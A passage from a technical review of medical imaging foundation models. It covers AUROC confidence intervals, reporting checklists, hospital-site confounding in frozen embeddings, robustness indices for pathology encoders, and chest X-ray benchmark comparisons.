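1. A² is 0.7225, Q₁ is 0.85/1.15 = 0.7391, and Q₂ is 1.445/1.85 = 0.7811.
2. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.1275, 19 × 0.0166 = 0.316, and 79 × 0.0586 = 4.628. They add up to 5.071.
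3. Dividing by 20 × 80 = 1,600 gives 0.00317, and the square root of that is 0.056.
4. The 95% interval is 0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.056, or 0.74 to 0.96.

The classifier could be mediocre or excellent, and this test can't tell which. The table shows what happens with other test sets if the AUROC is still 0.85:

| With TB | Without TB | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 800 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
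| 80 | 80 | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.82 to 0.88 |

Adding 720 patients without TB barely changes the precision, because there are only 20 patients with TB. Sensitivity depends only on those 20. If the classifier flags 18 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, the World Health Organization's minimum, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%.

Hanley and McNeil's formula fails when one group is very small. With six TB patients and 24 others, an AUROC of 0.85 would have an interval from 0.65 to 1.05, although no AUROC can exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so its intervals are too narrow if patients have several images each. The bootstrap handles repeated images by drawing patients at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original. It computes the AUROC for each of about 2,000 such samples and takes the range of the middle 95%. It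 doesn't solve the problem of a tiny group, however. For stage S2 or later on scanner B2, every resample would have reused the same five negative patients, so Pritha and colleagues reported no interval.

All these intervals reflect only chance in which patients were sampled at one site, not differences between sites. In the liver audit, the DINOv2 probe had a C of 0.625 on scanner A, 0.594 on B1 and 0.511 on B2, and no interval from one scanner would have predicted the results on the other two.

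*Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI*, a benchmark of brain MRI in Nigeria, had low statistical power, meaning too few patients to detect a difference reliably. It used scans of 88 people from three centres, with 79 or 80 people for each type of scan. Akinmuleya, Akano and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings from four brain encoders to distinguish dementia, Parkinson's disease and healthy controls, and compared them with a three-dimensional vision transformer trained from scratch.

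On T1-weighted scans, a standard type of MRI, the transformer was right for 50.7% of people and the four frozen encoders for 38.1% to 39.3%, a difference of about nine or ten people out of 79. Always answering "dementia" would have been right for 39%. The team compared the models using paired t-tests on accuracy in five folds of about 16 people each. Of the 16 comparisons (four encoders on four kinds of input), three had a p-value below 0.05, all on T1-weighted scans. The smallest was 0.021, so none would meet the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.003 for 16 comparisons.

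The benchmark is too small to show that training from scratch beats frozen encoders on such patients. It does raise concerns about the frozen encoders, because classifiers using three of the four predicted dementia for almost everyone when given two types of scan together. Poor tuning may explain some of this, since the team trained every linear classifier with the same fixed settings.

The benchmark has other problems that more patients would not fix. The controls were 34 years old on average, while the people with dementia were 65 and those with Parkinson's disease 61, so a classifier could do well by estimating age. The folds were split by person rather than by centre, so the results don't show how any of the models would do at a new centre.

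### What a report should state

Two checklists apply to most studies of this kind. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) has 27 items for studies that develop or test a prediction model. The *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* by Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues (2024) has 44 items for imaging studies. Kachmar and colleagues rechecked the guidance on 30 September 2026 and still treat both as current. For studies that measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test, they add *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* by Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025). Studies of foundation models now have their own guideline, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026).

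The checklists cover what to disclose, so a complete report can still describe a badly designed study. They also use different terms. CLAIM discourages the word "validation", because machine-learning researchers often use it for tuning, and prefers "external testing", so a reader should check what a paper means by "validated".

**Counts per site.** TRIPOD+AI asks for the number and location of centres, and for the sample size and number of outcome events in each data source. For the five hospitals, a report might include this table:

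| Hospital | Patients | X-rays | Patients with TB | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 120 | 30 | Training and tuning |
| B | 50 | 100 | 10 | Training and tuning |
| C | 50 | 100 | 8 | Training and tuning |
| D | 40 | 80 | 2 | Training and tuning |
| E | 100 | 100 | 20 | External validation |

Half of A's patients have TB but only 5% of D's do, so a classifier that recognised the hospital could use it to help predict TB. D also has too few TB patients to give a meaningful leave-one-site-out result. CLAIM recommends explaining how the test set size was chosen. When no more specific method exists, it suggests calculating the size from the expected AUROC and the desired width of its confidence interval.

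**Calibration.** TRIPOD+AI recommends plotting predicted probabilities against observed frequencies and describing any recalibration. The hospitals should do this for each site. In the liver audit, the deep network ranked patients better than chance on new scanners. But at a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy for cirrhosis on each scanner (62%, 39% and 48%) was the same as if it had called nobody cirrhotic.

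Under TRIPOD+AI, a report should give performance with confidence intervals in key subgroups, and under CLAIM it should state in which groups the classifier worked best and worst. For TB, the groups should include people with HIV, people who have had TB before, older people and each type of X-ray machine. If only six of E's TB patients have HIV, the report should give that number and state that it is too small to determine how well the classifier works for them.

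Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should report the number of participants and events in each analysis, including tuning, and CLAIM adds how they selected the final model and which weights they froze. With frozen embeddings, data can influence development through the images used to pretrain the encoder, the choice of encoder and pooling, the means used for standardisation, the penalty λ and the threshold.

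In the liver audit, the team had used scanner B2 to guide the design of its deep network, so B2 was development data even when it was held out of training. The network's AUROC for cirrhosis on B2 was higher when B2 was held out (0.717) than when it was in the training data (0.587), the opposite of what one would expect for an unseen scanner. Similarly, if the hospitals try five encoders on hospital E and report the best one, E becomes development data, and they need a sixth hospital for the external test.

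## How a classifier comes to rely on the hospital instead of the disease

In the liver audit, a cropping error became a misleading sign of cirrhosis, and the team could correct it. Most differences between hospitals are harder to remove because they are part of the images. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) lists several for tissue slides, including how doctors take the biopsy, how the laboratory prepares, cuts and stains the tissue, and which scanner it uses. Together, these differences leave a site signature on a hospital's slides.

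Pretraining tends to preserve technical differences between hospitals. Kömen and colleagues point out that self-supervised methods are designed to capture any difference between images, including technical ones. In the method behind DINOv2 and RAD-DINO, for example, a student network learns to match a teacher network's output for another crop of the same image. Both crops share a stain and a scanner, so an encoder that represents the stain can match them more easily. Developers randomly change the crops' colours to counter this, but these changes don't reproduce every difference between two laboratories.

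But the signature can already be obvious in the raw image, so it doesn't have to come from pretraining. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, trained linear probes to identify which of six sites had scanned a person's brain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.95 with an encoder pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans and 0.96 with the same network before any training. A probe that used no network, only scans shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, also scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for the person's sex.

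Part of this signal may come from the position and shape of the head, because Rahbar did not remove the skull from the images or align the scans to a template. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026), another brain MRI study, identified the site from outlines of the head alone with a score of 0.73 to 0.86, compared with 0.22 from age, sex and diagnosis together.

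### A classifier that uses only the hospital

A site signature does harm when the site also predicts the label. Suppose a team collects 100 diseased and 100 healthy cases from two hospitals:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 10 | 90 | 100 |

As with sites X and Y earlier, a classifier that recognises only the hospital looks good on the pooled data. If it scores every case from A as 1 and every case from B as 0, it ranks 8,100 of the 10,000 pairs correctly and ties on 1,800. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90 on the pooled data, but only 0.5 within either hospital.

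Cramér's V measures how strongly the label and the hospital go together in a dataset. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as it can be:

V = √( χ² / (M × min(Y − 1, H − 1)) ), with χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

M is the number of cases, Y the number of classes and H the number of hospitals. The sum is over the cells of the table, where O is the count in a cell and E is the count it would have if label and hospital were unrelated. In the example every E is 100 × 100 / 200 = 50. Each count differs from 50 by 40, so each cell contributes 40² / 50 = 32, χ² is 4 × 32 = 128 and V is √(128/200) = 0.8.

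With equal numbers in each class and from each hospital, a classifier that uses only the hospital has a pooled AUROC of 0.5 + V/2. Even a V of 0.25 gives an AUROC of 0.625.

The hospitals collecting TB X-rays can run the same check on their own data. In the sample report above, the four training hospitals had 30 TB patients out of 60, 10 out of 50, 8 out of 50 and 2 out of 40. V for this table is 0.40, and a classifier that scored each patient by their hospital's TB rate would have a pooled AUROC of 0.74. If their probe reached 0.80 in pooled cross-validation, much of that could come from recognising the hospital. They can do this calculation before extracting any embeddings because it needs only the labels.

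### Why training picks up the signature

A classifier that relies on the hospital is fitting its training data correctly, because the hospital does predict the disease in those data. In the two-hospital example, 90% of A's cases are diseased, so the odds of disease are 9 to 1 before anyone looks at the tissue. Suppose a patient from A has tissue whose appearance is five times as likely in a healthy patient as in a diseased one. If hospital and tissue appearance are independent within each class, the best prediction for this dataset combines them into odds of 9 to 5, a probability of 0.64. If A later sends equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, the correct probability for the same tissue is 1/6, or 0.17, but the classifier will still return 0.64.

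The nearest-prototype classifier, which averages the embeddings of each class, shows how the hospital signature gets into the weights. The diseased prototype is an average of 90% hospital A images and 10% hospital B images, and the healthy prototype is the reverse. If the disease changes embeddings in the same way at both hospitals, subtracting the healthy prototype from the diseased one leaves the effect of the disease plus 0.8 times the difference between the two hospitals' typical embeddings. If that difference is much larger than the effect of the disease, it will dominate the score.

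For tissue, the difference between hospitals is often larger than the difference due to disease. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used several tissue encoders to compute embeddings of lung cancer patches from five sites. They then found the principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. With Phikon and UNI, the first ten components identified the site almost as well as the whole embedding of 768 or 1,024 numbers. With CTransPath and Virchow, 20 to 30 components were enough. An L2 penalty gives little protection because it discourages reliance on small differences, and the differences between sites are among the largest.

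The same study measured the distance from one randomly chosen tumour patch in a set of lymph node slides to other patches. Tumour patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the same hospital. This is only one patch, but it illustrates the risk for nearest-neighbour and prototype classifiers, which suit hospitals with very few labels.

### The robustness index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a score for which signal dominates an embedding. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings (k = 50) and computed

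robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

The test set had 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five sites in the TCGA archive. The number of times similar embeddings shared a cancer type was divided by the number of times they shared a hospital, after adding up each count over all patches. A ratio above 1 means that similar embeddings share a cancer type more often than a hospital, and the ratio has no upper limit.

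Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only one of the ten tissue encoders above 1. Virchow and UNI2-h came next at 0.93, then UNI at 0.88, Phikon at 0.84 and Phikon-v2 at 0.74. Logistic regression on the embeddings identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. De Jong and colleagues also examined the patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital as the patch, compared with 20% expected by chance.

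PathoROB, the benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues built afterwards, uses a different formula under the same name. It discards neighbours that share both the class and the hospital, because their similarity could come from either, and neighbours that share neither. The index is the proportion of the remaining neighbours that share the class, so it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one patch has these 50 neighbours:

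| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 36 | 4 |
| Other cancer type | 9 | 1 |

The 2025 ratio is 40/45, or 0.89. The PathoROB index is 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31. The 36 neighbours that share both class and hospital count in the numerator and denominator of the 2025 ratio and move it towards 1, which hides how few similar patches come from another hospital. A score of 0.9 therefore means different things in the two versions.

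According to BIFOLD, the research institute that did much of the work, PathoROB contains four datasets with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. The team tested 20 tissue encoders and could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. The robustness index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, as Ebbert and Della Corte report, and tended to be higher for encoders with more training data (rank correlation 0.69). *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports an average index of 0.72 for a separate set of ten encoders.

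BIFOLD adds that encoders trained on both images and text were among the best. A likely reason is that text about a slide describes the tissue and rarely the stain, so learning to match the two does less to make the encoder represent the stain. The benchmark is public, but some of its developers have a stake in the results because they work at Aignostics, a company that cites PathoROB scores as evidence for its own encoder, Atlas 2.

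### A margin for every patch

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, recomputed the PathoROB index for 20 encoders on lymph node patches from two hospitals, using the 11 nearest neighbours. Only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the score, because all the neighbours of the other patches fell into the discarded groups. The contributing patches also differed between encoders, which makes comparisons between them less reliable.

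Their alternative, CRoMa, gives every patch its own score. It searches as far as necessary for the five nearest patches with the same class from another hospital, at average distance d₁, and the five nearest with another class from the same hospital, at average distance d₂:

CRoMa = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

With d₁ = 0.30 and d₂ = 0.20, the score is −0.10/0.50 = −0.20, so for this patch the hospital matters more than the tissue. The table gives some of their results on the lymph node patches:

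| Encoder | Hospital identified by nearest neighbours | PathoROB index | Median CRoMa | Patches at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 95.4% | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| H-optimus-1 | 97.8% | 0.664 | 0.08 | 21.9% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 100.0% | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |

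CRoMa and the PathoROB index rank the 20 encoders almost identically (rank correlation 0.95), so a hospital that only wants to pick an encoder gains little from CRoMa. Unlike the index, CRoMa shows which patches are vulnerable. Even Virchow2 has a group of vulnerable patches, and the worst tenth of patches had a negative average score for all 20 encoders.

These scores depend on the dataset as much as on the encoder. On patches of oesophageal tissue, Phikon-v2 had a PathoROB index of 0.741 instead of 0.019, and none of the encoders had a negative median CRoMa. A published score is therefore a weak guide for a different organ or set of hospitals. Both measures require someone to record the hospital for each image, and neither can detect an unrecorded confounder.

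### Raising the correlation on purpose

The clearest evidence that classifiers use the signature comes from experiments that change only the link between hospital and label. In a 2024 study, Kömen and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise tumour in lymph node patches from two Dutch hospitals, Radboud and Utrecht. Every training set had 30,000 patches, half of them tumour. Radboud supplied 50%, 67%, 83% or 100% of the tumour patches and Utrecht supplied the rest, while the normal patches were split the opposite way. These splits gave V values of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Every probe was tested on the same patches, which reversed the link, with normal tissue from Radboud and tumour from Utrecht.

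Accuracy was above 90% at V = 0 and had dropped noticeably by V = 0.67. At V = 1 it was below 50%, worse than guessing, because the probes had learned to label Radboud's patches as tumour. Adjusting the stain colours beforehand helped in the more extreme settings, but accuracy at V = 1 was still below chance. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the whole test set came from four slides, with 2,500 patches from each. V = 1 is also an unfair test of any classifier, because the training data at that setting gives no way to tell the disease from the hospital.

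Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran a similar experiment on whole slides. In their test set, hospital and label were unrelated, so a classifier that used only the hospital would score 50%. They trained at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with six frozen encoders and four datasets: benign and malignant skin tumours, lymph nodes with and without metastases, two types of breast cancer, and two types of lung cancer. They pooled the patches with attention or TransMIL, a small transformer that lets patches exchange information before pooling. They ran each setting with ten random training sets for each of five test folds.

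Their combined score, AUCC, is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. If balanced accuracy were 90%, 88%, 80%, 68% and 50% at the five levels, the AUCC would be 76.5%. The table gives the AUCC in percent:

| Encoder | Pretrained with text | Four datasets, attention | Four datasets, TransMIL | Breast cancer only, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | yes | 85.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 |
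| KEEP | yes | 76.5 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| Virchow2 | no | 72.2 | 70.5 | 66.6 |
| UNI2 | no | 71.9 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| H-optimus-1 | no | 67.7 | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| Kaiko | no | 67.3 | 65.3 | 61.7 |

Balanced accuracy fell as V rose for most combinations. CONCH and KEEP were the exceptions on breast cancer, where they lost little accuracy even at high V. They also had the best robustness index and the least clustering by hospital on a second measure, FM-SI, from *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025). Attention pooling beat TransMIL for five of the six encoders, but the average gap was 1.2 points, much smaller than the gap between encoders.

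The AUCC depends on both how accurate a classifier is without any correlation and how much accuracy it loses as the correlation grows. KEEP with attention pooling scored only 54.8% on the lymph node slides, which could mean that the classifier relied on the hospital or that it couldn't find small metastases. The breast cancer set is also small, with 39 slides of the rarer type.

Carretero and colleagues then applied ComBat to the embeddings. It lowered the AUCC in 34 of the 48 combinations of encoder, pooling and dataset, and the average change was −0.6 points. It raised the AUCC in 9 of 12 combinations on the lymph node slides but lowered it in 11 of 12 on breast cancer, including a drop of 8.5 points for KEEP with attention. Where the AUCC fell, ComBat may have removed some disease signal along with the difference between hospitals, as it probably did on Pritha and colleagues' tissue patches.

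### Containing the site and using it

High accuracy at identifying the hospital proves that an embedding contains the site signature, but not that a disease classifier trained on the embedding uses it. For example, an embedding could consist of two numbers, z₁, which depends only on the hospital, and z₂, which depends only on the disease. A site probe could identify the hospital perfectly from z₁, but a disease classifier with a weight of 0 on z₁ would give patients with the same disease status the same score at every hospital.

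Several results show that embeddings can contain a strong hospital or scanner signal without the classifier relying heavily on it. In the 2024 experiment, newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow contained a stronger hospital signal than the older Ciga encoder, yet their tumour probes were slightly more accurate and more stable at the intermediate levels of correlation. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examined a network trained to recognise standard views in fetal ultrasound. Its embeddings also identified the scanner, but the weights for recognising the view had little correlation with the weights for recognising the scanner, even after the team had trained the network to do both. Rahbar removed the directions in the brain embeddings that a linear probe used to identify the site, and classifiers that predicted a single label performed no worse at unseen sites. Those classifiers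 were already weak, though, so their performance had little room to fall.

Bowel cancer slides provide a more direct comparison. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, trained attention-based classifiers on eight frozen encoders to predict survival. They tested the classifiers on 2,875 patients with two tissue sections each, one stained and scanned in the United Kingdom and the other stained in Norway and scanned on five machines. A perfect classifier would put all the images of one patient in the same class. Agreement between pairs of images from the same patient averaged about 75% with Hibou-L, 82% with Phikon-v2 and 85% to 91% with the other six. Much of the disagreement came with a change of laboratory or scanner, so the classifiers were using technical information.

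But the amount of scanner information did not predict the amount of disagreement. Henriksen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one set of patients to identify the scanner, then tested it on another set. Its accuracy was 98.6% with Hibou-L, the lowest of the eight models, and above 99.8% with UNI and Virchow2, whose classifiers were much more consistent.

Scores that compare the hospital and disease signals better predict how much a classifier will rely on the hospital. Grisi and colleagues repeated the experiment of raising V from 0 to 1 with linear probes on their 20 encoders. Encoders with a higher median CRoMa lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets when the test hospitals were also in the training data. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.85 at unseen hospitals, where other differences also affect accuracy. The PathoROB index predicted the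 losses about as well. Almost every tissue embedding contains information about the hospital, so it is more useful to measure how strong that signal is compared with the disease signal.

A site probe can also fail to detect a site signature that is still present. In *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, probes trained on the original brain scans identified the site with a balanced accuracy of only 0.25 after a program called HACA3 had made the scans look alike, but new probes trained on the altered scans reached 0.77. A hospital that adjusts its images or embeddings therefore has to retrain the site probe before drawing any conclusion. It should also use equal numbers of images from each site, as *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) does with 7,000 X-rays per site, so that the accuracy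 expected from guessing is clear.

Simulated changes are not a reliable substitute for real ones. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) found that the blood cell encoder DinoBloom was insensitive to simulated stain changes. But a probe on DinoBloom-L, the largest version they tested, fell from a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over cell types) of 0.997 on familiar images to 0.552 on images from another laboratory and scanner.

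For a linear probe, a hospital can measure use directly. The average difference in score between healthy patients from hospitals A and B is

shift = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + w₇₆₈(a₇₆₈ − b₇₆₈)

where the a's and b's are the two groups' average embeddings and the w's are the probe's weights. Suppose the hospitals differ by 3 units in one number and nowhere else. With a weight of 0.02 on that number, the shift is 0.06 and hardly matters. With a weight of 0.8 it is 2.4, enough to raise a healthy patient's predicted probability from 0.12 to 0.60.

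A large shift is a warning but not proof, because the healthy patients at A may really be different, for example if more of them have old TB scars. Henriksen and colleagues ruled out this kind of explanation for differences between scanners by scanning the same tissue on several machines. Doing the same with X-rays would expose patients to radiation a second time, so the TB hospitals will usually have to compare patients with similar ages and histories instead.

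## Results for chest X-rays

The claim that a few dozen labels can be enough to train a chest X-ray classifier comes mainly from Google's 2022 study of CXR Foundation, the encoder behind the 45-image TB result. Google pretrained the encoder on ordinary photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from Northwestern Medicine in the United States and Apollo Hospitals in India, using the normal-or-abnormal labels described earlier.

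The team then trained classifiers on subsets of different sizes and compared them with networks pretrained only on photographs. Uddin and Sellergren report that pretraining on X-rays cut the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 600, regardless of the network design or initial photograph collection. With up to 85 labelled images, small classifiers on the frozen embeddings did better than fully fine-tuned networks. The TB classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.95 on X-rays from outside the training data. This was non-inferior to radiologists, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. With 528 X-rays, a classifier on frozen embeddings again did better than a fully fine-tuned network at predicting severe COVID-19 outcomes.

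The 600-fold reduction is a maximum, and TB is a favourable case for an encoder pretrained on X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. Google reports that few-label classifiers using the current version of CXR Foundation reach a mean AUROC of 0.898 across five common findings. It warns that the encoder may not generalise to countries, patients or machines outside its training data.

### How many labels other findings need

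Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings for 21 findings extracted from MIMIC-CXR reports. They used between 5 and 1,000 positive cases and five negative cases for each positive one, so 50 positives meant 300 labelled X-rays. They repeated each experiment ten times. The encoders were a version of RAD-DINO, two encoders trained on about a million images with text (XrayCLIP and XraySigLIP), and a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs. The table gives the AUROC for six of the findings with all the available training cases:

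| Finding | ResNet-50 | RAD-DINO | XrayCLIP | XraySigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung scarring (fibrosis) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Air around the lung | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Mass in a lung lobe | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Rib fracture | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Collarbone fracture | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

XraySigLIP scored at least 0.90 on 12 of the 20 findings with a reported score, compared with 7 of 20 for XrayCLIP, 2 of 21 for RAD-DINO and none for the ResNet-50. Scores varied as much between findings as between encoders, and collarbone fractures were hard to detect with all four.

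The training method probably lowered these scores. Nechaev and colleagues randomly cropped the training X-rays to 3–33% of their area and rotated them by up to 90 degrees, so many crops would have missed the finding. RAD-DINO scored 0.71 for an enlarged heart here but 0.826 on Emory's X-rays in the small-lesion study. The comparison also favours XrayCLIP and XraySigLIP, because their training text included the MIMIC-CXR reports that supplied the labels.

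The team also tested whether a short learning curve can forecast a long one. They fitted

AUROC(n) = α − β / n^γ

where n is the number of positive cases, α is the level at which the curve flattens, and β and γ set how quickly it gets there. With α = 0.95, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the curve reaches 0.90 at about 27 positives. If α is 0.91 instead, it takes about 267. A small error in the estimated plateau can therefore change the forecast tenfold.

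Some of the published forecasts were too high. The curve for XraySigLIP, fitted to results with fewer than 50 positives, predicted an AUROC of 0.90 for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) at 67 positives, but the score with all the data was 0.81. For rib fractures it predicted 0.90 at 92 positives, and the final score was 0.87. The average error fell quickly until the fit included 50 to 100 positives, which is a reasonable minimum for a hospital using such a curve for planning.

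### Newer encoders at equal label counts

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-WIN*, compared encoders at very small label counts, although they fine-tuned the encoders instead of freezing them. Their own encoder, X-WIN, learned from chest X-rays and from CT scans, by predicting how a chest would look from another angle. Ark+ is a later version of Ark. The task was to separate COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal chests in a dataset called COVIDx, and the table gives the mean AUROC over five random draws of the labels:

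| Encoder | 4 per class | 8 per class | 16 per class | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.793 | 0.852 | 0.884 | 0.971 |
| CheXFound | 0.823 | 0.883 | 0.897 | 0.977 |
| CheXWorld | 0.843 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.981 |
| Ark+ | 0.872 | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.985 |
| X-WIN | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.993 |

Ark+ scored 0.079 higher than RAD-DINO with four labels per class and 0.014 higher with all the labels, so the choice of encoder mattered most when labels were scarcest. X-WIN's developers ran the test. COVIDx combines several public collections, so part of every score may come from recognising which collection an image came from.

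The encoders MedImageInsight and CXR Foundation performed similarly with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative X-rays per finding. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* tested four findings in each dataset, using classifiers built from decision trees on frozen embeddings. MedImageInsight scored higher in five of the eight comparisons and CXR Foundation in two, with one tie. No gap exceeded 0.041.

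The broadest independent comparison is *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025), from Emory University. The team trained linear probes on eight frozen encoders, using 4,758 X-rays from a public dataset for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse) and 5,000 of Emory's own X-rays for an enlarged heart. Half the patients in each set had the condition. The team split the data by patient and trained each probe on 64% of the images, about 3,000.

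| Encoder | Pneumothorax | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 0.964 | 0.939 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.958 | 0.945 |
| CheXagent | 0.954 | 0.940 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.915 | 0.922 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.913 | 0.932 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.877 | 0.892 |
| SigLIP2 (general-purpose) | 0.871 | 0.866 |
| DINOv2 (general-purpose) | 0.870 | 0.842 |

CheXagent's pretraining data included the pneumothorax dataset, so its score there is probably too high. Ark+ may have a similar advantage because it was trained on labels from many public datasets. MedImageInsight also came first in the Wisconsin comparison, which makes it a sound first choice for a hospital with a few thousand labels.

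Fine-tuning added little to the best encoders in the Emory test. It raised RAD-DINO's pneumothorax score from 0.915 to 0.924 and lowered MedImageInsight's score for an enlarged heart from 0.945 to 0.937. By contrast, in *MedImageInsight for Thoracic Cavity Health Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025), a fine-tuned MedImageInsight separated normal from abnormal X-rays with an AUROC of 0.888 and outperformed every classifier trained on its frozen embeddings in both AUROC and calibration.

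Encoders from 2026 have mostly been tested in other ways. *Med-AR* (2026) fine-tuned its encoder and rival encoders with the same classification head. Its own encoder did best on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, and Ark+ and CheXFound did best among the older encoders. *RadJEPA* compared its encoder with RAD-DINO inside models that combine images and text. These results don't show how well either new encoder would work if it were frozen and the classifier had 50 labels to train on.

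### Small pneumothorax without a chest tube

The Emory averages mask a serious failure on pneumothorax. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by draining the air through a chest tube, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the thin edge of the collapsed lung. In the Emory data, 1,753 of the 2,379 patients with a pneumothorax had a tube (74%), compared with 266 of the 2,379 without a pneumothorax (11%). A classifier that detected only tubes would have an AUROC of 0.81 for pneumothorax.

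Among the quarter of pneumothorax cases with the smallest area, the frozen MedImageInsight probe detected 96.7% of those with a tube and the MedSigLIP probe 95.6%. In the 138 cases without a tube, every encoder's sensitivity fell to about the level of random guessing. After fine-tuning, MedImageInsight detected 72.0% of these cases and Ark+ 58.6%. Patients without a tube most need the diagnosis, because a tube means that a doctor has probably already made it.

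Probes trained to outline the pneumothorax also did poorly. The team measured overlap with the true outline by the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Frozen encoders scored 0.219 to 0.433, while SegFormer, a network the team trained from scratch, scored 0.478. On the outline of the heart, frozen encoders scored 0.890 to 0.942. These probes used patch embeddings, so pooling over the whole image, which was the problem in the small-lesion study, can't be the only reason frozen encoders do poorly on subtle findings.

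### From one hospital to another

Researchers knew before foundation models that chest X-ray classifiers can fail at new hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained a network end to end on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, 2018). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana University. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at NIH, so sorting patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. When the team resampled the training data to make pneumonia equally common at both hospitals, the gap between the internal and Indiana results disappeared.

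DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a more extreme case, in which the COVID-19 X-rays came from one collection and the other X-rays from another. Networks trained on these data classified held-out images from the same collections almost perfectly but did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. They relied partly on the letters that mark the left or right side of the image and on the position of the patient's shoulders.

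Frozen embeddings have had fewer tests of this kind. The Emory, Wisconsin and X-WIN comparisons all trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset, but *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* trained linear pneumonia classifiers on frozen embeddings of NIH X-rays and tested them on CheXpert, from Stanford. The AUROC rose from 0.62 on held-out NIH images to 0.73 on CheXpert for one frozen encoder, and from 0.59 to 0.80 for another.

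Label quality is the most likely explanation. Software extracted the NIH labels from reports, and wrong labels in a test set lower a good classifier's measured AUROC. The same encoders scored 0.78 and 0.72 on a pneumonia dataset from the Radiological Society of North America, made up of NIH X-rays that radiologists relabelled. These scores are low and varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.10, but they show that the difference between an internal and an external AUROC reflects both the new hospital and any difference in label quality.

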